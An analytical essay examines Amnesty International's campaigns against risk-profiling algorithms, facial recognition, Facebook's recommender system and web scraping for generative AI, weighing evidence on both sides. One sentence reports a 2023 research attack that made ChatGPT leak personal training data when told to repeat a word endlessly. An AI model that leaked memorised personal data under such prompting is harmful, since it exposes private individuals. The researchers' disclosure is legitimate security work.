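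Amnesty had earlier investigated two narrower police systems. In the Dutch city of Roermond, police monitored passing traffic and scored vehicles to find likely pickpockets and shoplifters. Amnesty concluded in 2020 that the project amounted to mass surveillance and discriminated against people from Eastern Europe. In London, the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix listed and scored suspected gang members. Amnesty found in 2018 that the police had no clear criteria for adding or removing names and did not tell people they were on it. The police shared the data with schools, job centres and housing associations. About 78% of those listed were Black. The police stopped using the matrix in 2024, after the data protection regulator intervened and the campaign group Liberty brought a legal challenge.

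### The case for a ban

In June 2026, Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* called for a ban on these systems in law enforcement, social security and migration, even where a human makes the final decision. The ban would cover simple checklists as well as machine learning. Amnesty bases the demand on its own cases and a survey of 133 peer-reviewed publications from 1965 to 2026. It also consulted nine academics and looked for papers with more favourable findings. But it does not state its criteria for including papers, so readers cannot tell how well they represent the research.

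The argument begins with the data used to train the models. A bank can check within minutes whether a card payment was genuine by asking the customer, but benefit fraud depends on intent, which a court may take years to establish. Agencies therefore train their models on something easier to record, such as incorrect applications, and so treat honest mistakes as a sign of fraud. Police models that use re-arrest as a measure of reoffending have a similar flaw, because arrests also depend on whom officers choose to watch.

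Removing ethnicity from the data still leaves proxies for it, which an auditor may miss by testing variables one at a time. According to Amnesty International, ethnicity is weakly correlated with many variables, including housing, type of job and spending. The results of welfare checks may also be used to train the next version of a model, which creates the same feedback loop as in policing.

Amnesty finally argues that states cannot justify the resulting inequality, because the European Court of Human Rights requires "very weighty reasons" for differences based on race. Amnesty knows of no case in which a court accepted statistics as sufficient justification for risk profiling. It holds that a correlation should be treated as spurious until someone shows a cause.

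Amnesty asks too much of predictions in expecting them to identify causes. Its example is that ice cream sales and drownings rise together because both depend on hot weather, but a lifeguard service could still use ice cream sales to decide when to put more staff on the beach. Correlations are enough for deciding where to look, provided they continue to hold. Amnesty's stronger argument is that a useful correlation may still be an unlawful reason to investigate someone.

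### How many innocent people a model flags

Suppose a city has 10,000 benefit claimants, and 1% of them, or 100 people, commit fraud. A risk-scoring model correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claimants, which is 495 people. The city then has 575 people to check, of whom 80, or 14%, committed fraud.

A city official would compare this with random checks, which find fraud 1% of the time. To catch 80 fraudsters that way, the city would have to check about 8,000 people, 7,920 of them honest. Using the model spares more than 7,400 honest people an investigation.

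Amnesty would reply that six out of seven people on the list have done nothing wrong, and ask who those six are. Suppose a minority makes up a fifth of claimants and commits fraud at the same 1% rate as everyone else, but receives half of the false flags. An honest claimant from the minority then has a 12.5% chance of being on the list, compared with about 3% for any other honest claimant. Random checks would give honest claimants in both groups the same chance of being selected.

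Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and the education agency used a risk profile to look for recipients who really lived at home. Between 28% and 39% of the checks based on the profile found a problem, compared with 3.6% to 3.8% of random checks. Amnesty International calls the profile a severe operational failure because more than 60% of the students it selected were innocent. Random selection, which Amnesty recommends as an alternative, does far worse by that standard, since over 96% of the students it selects are innocent.

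The stronger objection is to the profile's criteria, which were a student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit found that only distance helped predict misuse, and that distance was also closely linked to a migration background. The ministry eventually concluded that the profile was discriminatory.

Whether wrong flags are acceptable also depends largely on what happens to the people flagged. A letter asking for a payslip is a small burden, and a city could reasonably send 495 unnecessary ones. Stopping people's benefit payments, as the Dutch tax authorities did, is a much larger burden.

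### Whether better design can remove the bias

Amnesty says there is no technical way to fix bias in risk scores. Engineers usually try to fix it by choosing a statistical definition of fairness, such as flagging the same share of men and women, and adjusting the model to meet it.

Reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, was correct for similar shares of the Black and white defendants it predicted would reoffend (63% and 59%). Yet ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated a higher risk. Researchers have since proved that when groups reoffend at different recorded rates, an imperfect model generally cannot be equally reliable for each group and also have the same rates of false positives and false negatives for each. An agency can therefore choose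 which of these inequalities to reduce, but generally cannot remove them all.

Amsterdam made perhaps the most serious attempt to build a fair risk score for welfare. Over five years it spent hundreds of thousands of euros on Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications to investigate. The city consulted academics and welfare recipients and audited the model for bias. An early version wrongly flagged migrants too often. After developers corrected this, the live pilot wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. It also worked no better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

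The agencies should have to show that their models work, although one failed pilot does not prove that every such model will fail. Amnesty International knows of no published evaluation in which a welfare fraud model performed well. Rotterdam's model used 315 pieces of information about each claimant and, by the city's own assessment, was only marginally better than chance.

Abandoning models does not remove bias, because somebody still has to decide whom to check. Dutch officials used only a database search to select every Ghanaian applicant for investigation. In a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that an algorithm could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants than the judges did, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities. That was a simulation, and Amnesty cites research suggesting that such tools have had little useful effect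 in real courts.

Random selection avoids both kinds of prejudice in choosing whom to check, though officials can still treat people differently when they visit them. In May 2026, a Dutch state committee on discrimination recommended replacing data-driven profiling with fair methods such as random selection, and found little convincing evidence that profiling was more efficient. Random selection requires many more checks for each case found. Amnesty International accepts this, arguing that states must guarantee equality even when it costs more.

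### The EU AI Act

While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Amnesty and other groups asked it to ban predictive policing, discriminatory profiling of migrants, and facial recognition for identification in public places, whether live or from recordings. The law came into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025.

The EU AI Act bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime, and the ban generally does not cover forecasts about places. The act also forbids police to use live facial recognition in public, with exceptions that include searching for missing people, preventing a terrorist attack and finding suspects in serious crimes. Police may identify people from recordings under certain conditions,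 and the act does not apply to systems used only for national security.

Most welfare and migration systems that Amnesty wants to ban would count as "high-risk" under the act, which lets agencies use them subject to requirements such as human oversight and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. The Dutch childcare model would probably have been legal if the authorities had met these requirements and removed the citizenship factor. The act might not have covered the student grant profile at all, because simple rules written by people do not count as AI. Amnesty wants the law to cover such rules, and points out that developers can convert some machine learning models into equivalent sets of rules.

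Amnesty criticised the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI for exempting national security and for giving states too much freedom in how they apply it to private companies.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as welfare and policing until as late as December 2027, as part of a package to simplify digital regulation. Amnesty opposed the package, which it saw as a retreat from existing protections.

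## Mass data collection: facial recognition, social media and generative AI

Amnesty's campaigns on facial recognition, social media and generative AI focus on the collection of personal data, while its objection to risk scores concerns how agencies use such data. Amnesty holds that indiscriminate mass surveillance is never a proportionate interference with privacy, however accurate or useful the system is. Its briefing *Unlawful by design* (2026), also titled *Violations in the Shell* in the text, extends the argument from cameras and advertising to chatbots.

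UN bodies support part of this. The Human Rights Committee holds that the right to privacy covers data banks run by companies as well as states, and the UN human rights office has said that information people share publicly is still protected. The word "never" is harder to defend, because the European Court of Human Rights has accepted that bulk interception of communications can be lawful with adequate safeguards. The court's Grand Chamber took that position in 2021, in a case brought by Amnesty and other groups against Britain's programme, which it found lacked such safeguards. Amnesty therefore still has to show, for each technology, why no safeguard would be enough.

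### Facial recognition and Ban the Scan

Facial recognition for identification compares a person's face with a database of faces to find out who they are. Software locates the face in an image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two photographs of the same person. It then scores how closely this template resembles each one in the database and reports any match above a set threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police want.

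Suppose a camera at a railway station scans 100,000 people in a day, ten of whom are on a police watchlist. The software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly matches one in every 10,000 of the others. The police receive about 19 alerts, roughly half of them wrong. Better software would make fewer errors, but it would still make a template of every passenger's face, which is what Amnesty objects to.

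In January 2021, Amnesty launched Ban the Scan, a campaign for states to outlaw the use, development, production, sale and export of facial recognition for identification. Amnesty's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) leaves aside one-to-one checks, such as an airport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph.

The ban would therefore also cover a detective who searches a database of arrest photographs for one suspect caught on a shop camera. The argument about scanning everybody applies less well here, because the software examines only the suspect's face and the database contains only people the police have arrested. It applies better when the database holds driving licence photographs or pictures copied from social media.

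### Counting cameras in New York

New York's police used facial recognition in 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019, according to an Amnesty text republished by the US-based Social Science Research Council. The police refused Amnesty's request for records, so Amnesty counted cameras instead. It used Amnesty Decoders, a platform launched in 2016 where volunteers do small research tasks online.

For Decode Surveillance NYC, volunteers tagged every camera they could see in Google Street View images of road junctions and recorded what each was attached to. More than 5,500 people took part in the first phase, which covered three of the city's five boroughs, according to Biometric Update's *New York Surveillance City*. Three volunteers examined each junction, and Amnesty used the median of their counts because it preferred undercounting cameras to overcounting them.

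Amnesty International's *Decode Surveillance NYC Methodology* (2022) reports 25,536 cameras at 43,406 junctions. About 87% were on buildings, and Amnesty assumed most of these were private. Only 2,266 were dome cameras on street lights, traffic signals or poles, the type most likely to belong to the police or the transport department.

Amnesty and its partners then compared the public cameras with police records of stop-and-frisk, the practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. In 2019, areas with more cameras per resident also had more stops per resident, even after the analysts adjusted for the share of Black and Hispanic residents. Amnesty announced that areas of the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens with more non-white residents had more cameras, but the Bronx result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In Manhattan, areas with more non-white residents had fewer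 cameras.

A camera's presence on the map does not prove that police used it for facial recognition. When the project began, Biometric Update's *Amnesty International logging every CCTV camera in NYC* pointed out that the count could not show how many cameras were used this way. The map is still relevant, because police can take a still image from almost any camera and run a facial recognition search on it later.

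The link with stop-and-frisk may also have other explanations. Police may send both cameras and patrols to places with more reported crime, and the published model does not account for crime rates. Dividing by the number of residents is also a problem, because a shopping street with few residents and thousands of visitors will have many cameras and many stops per resident even if the two are unrelated. Amnesty International mentions this problem for Manhattan, but it could affect busy streets in any borough. The analysts also found that people stopped in heavily monitored areas were no more likely to turn out innocent than people stopped elsewhere.

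Amnesty had better evidence of police use of facial recognition in the case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser. Police surrounded his flat for hours in August 2020, and images from the scene showed an officer with a facial recognition report on him. In 2021 Amnesty and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York legal group, sued for records about police surveillance of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. Such records can show whom the police searched for and why, which a count of cameras cannot. In 2022 a judge ordered the police to release about 2,700 documents. The two groups published findings from them in November 2025 and said they revealed discriminatory use of facial recognition.

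### Red Wolf in Hebron

Matt Mahmoudi, an Amnesty researcher who worked on the New York campaign, also investigated facial recognition in the occupied West Bank. About 33,000 Palestinians and 850 Israeli settlers live in the part of Hebron that Israel's army controls. Only the Palestinian residents have to use the checkpoints there, which many must cross to reach work, school or a doctor.

In 2022, witnesses at Checkpoint 56 described a new system called Red Wolf. It scans people's faces as they pass and searches databases that contain only Palestinians. According to Jordan News, it then shows green, yellow or red to guide soldiers on whether to let the person through, stop them for questioning or arrest them. If the system does not recognise someone, soldiers add that person's details, without needing their consent, so that it will recognise them in future. A resident named Eyad told Amnesty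 International that soldiers can stop people from reaching their own homes because their names are not in the database.

Israeli commanders have told soldiers since 2020 to photograph as many Palestinians as possible with a phone app called Blue Wolf, according to testimony from Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans. The app ranks units by the number of pictures they take.

Amnesty interviewed 21 people for the report, seven of them in Hebron. Breaking the Silence supplied accounts from military personnel, including a commander and two officers who served in early 2022. One of the researchers told Kawash (2023), in *‘The system learns to recognize you’*, that they could not examine the software. Residents and soldiers saw the system from opposite sides of the checkpoint, so their agreement is good evidence that it exists and that soldiers use it as described. Neither group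 could know how often it makes mistakes or how long the army keeps the data.

Amnesty chose not to approach Israeli officials during the research because of the risk to its staff and the risk of leaks. It wrote to the government on 19 April 2023, less than two weeks before publication, and had received no reply by the time it published. The Israeli military later said it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

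Israel closed off most of this part of Hebron to non-residents after a series of stabbing attacks in 2015. Amnesty International accepts that some of Israel's policies may have had legitimate security aims but calls their execution grossly disproportionate and discriminatory. The discrimination argument holds even if some facial recognition systems are lawful, because Israel makes Palestinians go through the checkpoint but not the settlers who live on nearby streets. Soldiers could discriminate in the same way with a paper list, but Red Wolf lets them do it faster and adds people to the list as they walk past.

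### The police case for scanning crowds

British police make the best-documented case for facial recognition. They park a van in a busy street, scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from these operations in the year to September 2025, some for serious violent and sexual offences. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts. The force says it almost immediately deletes the facial template of anyone who does not match. In January 2026 the British government announced that it would increase the number of vans from 10 to 50 and make them available to every force in England and Wales.

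Amnesty answers that the police scanned more than 3,000 people for each arrest, nearly all of whom they had no reason to suspect. It also argues that errors affect some groups more than others. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are a reason to keep checking for a disparity.

The British courts have not accepted that such scanning is always disproportionate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the law gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on watchlists. But it agreed with a lower court that the benefits of the operations outweighed their effect on the man who brought the case. The EU's AI Act, which allows live scanning for a short list of serious purposes, reflects a similar judgement.

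If the police do delete the template within a second, the intrusion on each passer-by is small. Amnesty has a better argument about what a government can later do with the same equipment. Hungary banned Pride marches in March 2025 and allowed police to use facial recognition to find and fine people who attended. Huge crowds still marched in Budapest that June, and the police said they would not fine the participants. In the Indian city of Hyderabad, volunteers working with Amnesty estimated in 2021 that cameras covered more than half the area of two neighbourhoods. A future government may remove the safeguards an earlier one wrote, but a ban would at least force it to buy the equipment again.

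### Facebook and the Rohingya

Companies collect far more data on most people than police cameras do. In *Surveillance Giants* (2019), Amnesty argued that Google and Facebook could not respect the right to privacy as long as they made their money by tracking people to target advertisements. Amnesty said that users' agreement to the tracking was not a free choice because modern life is difficult without the two companies' services. Facebook disagreed and pointed out that Amnesty itself advertised on the platform.

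*The Social Atrocity* (2022) deals with Facebook and the atrocities against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Anti-Rohingya posts had circulated for years on Facebook, which for many people in Myanmar was practically the whole internet.

Facebook's recommender system, the software that selects which posts each user sees, used data about people's past behaviour to predict which posts they would react to, comment on or share, and put those first. If a post calling the Rohingya invaders attracted hundreds of angry comments, the software treated them all as signs of interest, even those objecting to the post, and showed it to more users, whose reactions spread it further. Facebook also suggested groups to join and videos to watch next. Amnesty concluded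 that the company, now called Meta, had actively amplified hatred and so contributed substantially to the atrocities.

Much of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. In one from 2019, staff wrote of "compelling evidence" that recommendations and optimising for engagement helped hate speech flourish. According to another, about 70% of the views of a video featuring Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Rohingya speeches, came from Facebook's automatic suggestions. Amnesty also spoke to Rohingya refugees, one of whom had reported a hateful post and been told by Facebook that it did not break the rules. Activists had warned the company repeatedly from 2012 onwards, and in mid-2014 it had only one Burmese-speaking content reviewer.

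This is convincing evidence that the ranking system spread hatred and that Facebook ignored warnings, but it does not show how much of the violence would have happened anyway. Myanmar's army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived, and it ran a covert propaganda operation on the platform. None of the known documents measures the effect of ranking in Myanmar in 2017.

In the best experiment on the subject, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some American users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. On Facebook, these users saw less uncivil content, but their political attitudes barely changed. This suggests caution about claims that ranking alone turns people against each other, although results from a stable democracy are a poor guide to a country on the edge of ethnic cleansing. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company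 that contributes to a harm owes a remedy even if others were more to blame, so Amnesty does not have to prove that Facebook's role was decisive.

Meta admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using Facebook to incite violence in Myanmar. In response to Amnesty's report, it said it supported efforts to hold the army accountable and had given data to UN investigators. It had earlier refused a request from Rohingya refugees to pay for a $1 million education project in their camp, saying it did not engage in philanthropy.

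Amnesty has since tested TikTok by opening accounts for fictional 13-year-olds. In 2023 it reported that, after five to six hours of use, almost half the videos TikTok recommended to accounts that showed an interest in mental health were potentially harmful.

### Student protesters and migrants in the United States

Governments can also buy tools that search what people post. In August 2025 Amnesty published research on the American companies Palantir and Babel Street. Babel Street's software, Babel X, uses details such as a name or email address to gather social media posts and other information about a person. Palantir was building ImmigrationOS, a system to help US immigration authorities choose and track people for deportation. Amnesty warned that the US government could use such tools against migrants and against foreign students who had protested in support of Palestinians. Some of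 these students had lost their visas.

Amnesty relied largely on government records, including contracts, which are good evidence of what agencies bought and what the products can do. They do not prove that the software picked out any particular student, and officials could have found prominent protesters by reading the news. The threat to less prominent people is probably greater, because no official would have had time to read their posts without it.

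### Web scraping and generative AI

Developers train large AI models on text and images that automated programs copy from websites, a practice called web scraping. GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, depended heavily on Common Crawl, an archive that then covered at least 60 million web domains. Such archives contain a lot of personal material, and scrapers have collected patients' medical scans.

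Amnesty International compares scraping with the way companies build facial recognition databases. It argues that both involve copying personal data in bulk without people's knowledge or consent, and so fail the test of proportionality. In 2023, researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" endlessly, and it eventually produced personal information from its training data. Meta and Google let users opt out of having their data used for training, but opting out does not remove data that scrapers have already taken.

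The briefing also covers biased outputs, censorship and the energy and water that data centres consume, but it bases its call for a ban mainly on privacy. Amnesty wants companies to stop scraping personal data for training without consent, and states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems built on unlawful scraping. It also wants laws requiring companies to disclose how they collected their training data.

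Amnesty International is unclear about what makes scraping "unlawful". Its press release defines unlawful scraping as the bulk and mass collection of training data through the web. The recommendation in the briefing, which the Freelance's *Amnesty International denounces ‘AI’ breaches of human rights* quotes, adds the words "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". A developer that reliably filtered out personal data could comply with the longer version but not the shorter one.

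The difference matters because OpenAI told Amnesty that it excludes sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data and trains its models to refuse requests for private information. Amnesty did not verify this and wrote that such claims do not directly affect its findings, but under the longer definition they do. Meta sent links to its published policies and said it had no time for a detailed answer. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stability AI had not replied when the briefing came out.

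Companies can also object that the law often allows them to use public data. EU data protection law lets them process personal data without consent on several grounds, including a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities jointly accepted that AI developers may be able to rely on this ground, depending on factors such as the kind of data and what people could reasonably expect. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Both the authorities and the court weighed privacy against other interests, much as the test under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires. Amnesty bases its case on the Covenant, which neither body interpreted.

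The comparison with facial recognition has limits too. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a database of billions of scraped photographs solely so that its customers could identify strangers. A language model trained on someone's blog mostly picks up patterns of language and facts from it, so the typical intrusion is smaller, though the model may memorise some passages.

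A strict consent rule would outlaw most of today's leading chatbots, because nobody could ask permission from everyone whose words appear on 60 million domains. Amnesty says generative AI does not have to work this way and recommends small language models, which developers often train on specialised local data. These models can replace a chatbot for narrow tasks but not for the range of work people now give the largest models, and developers train many of them on scraped text too.

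The proposed ban would also apply only to standalone products such as chatbots and image generators, so a company barred from selling access to a model as a chatbot could still build it into a word processor. Amnesty's privacy argument applies equally to both products, because the scraping happened before the company decided how to sell the model.
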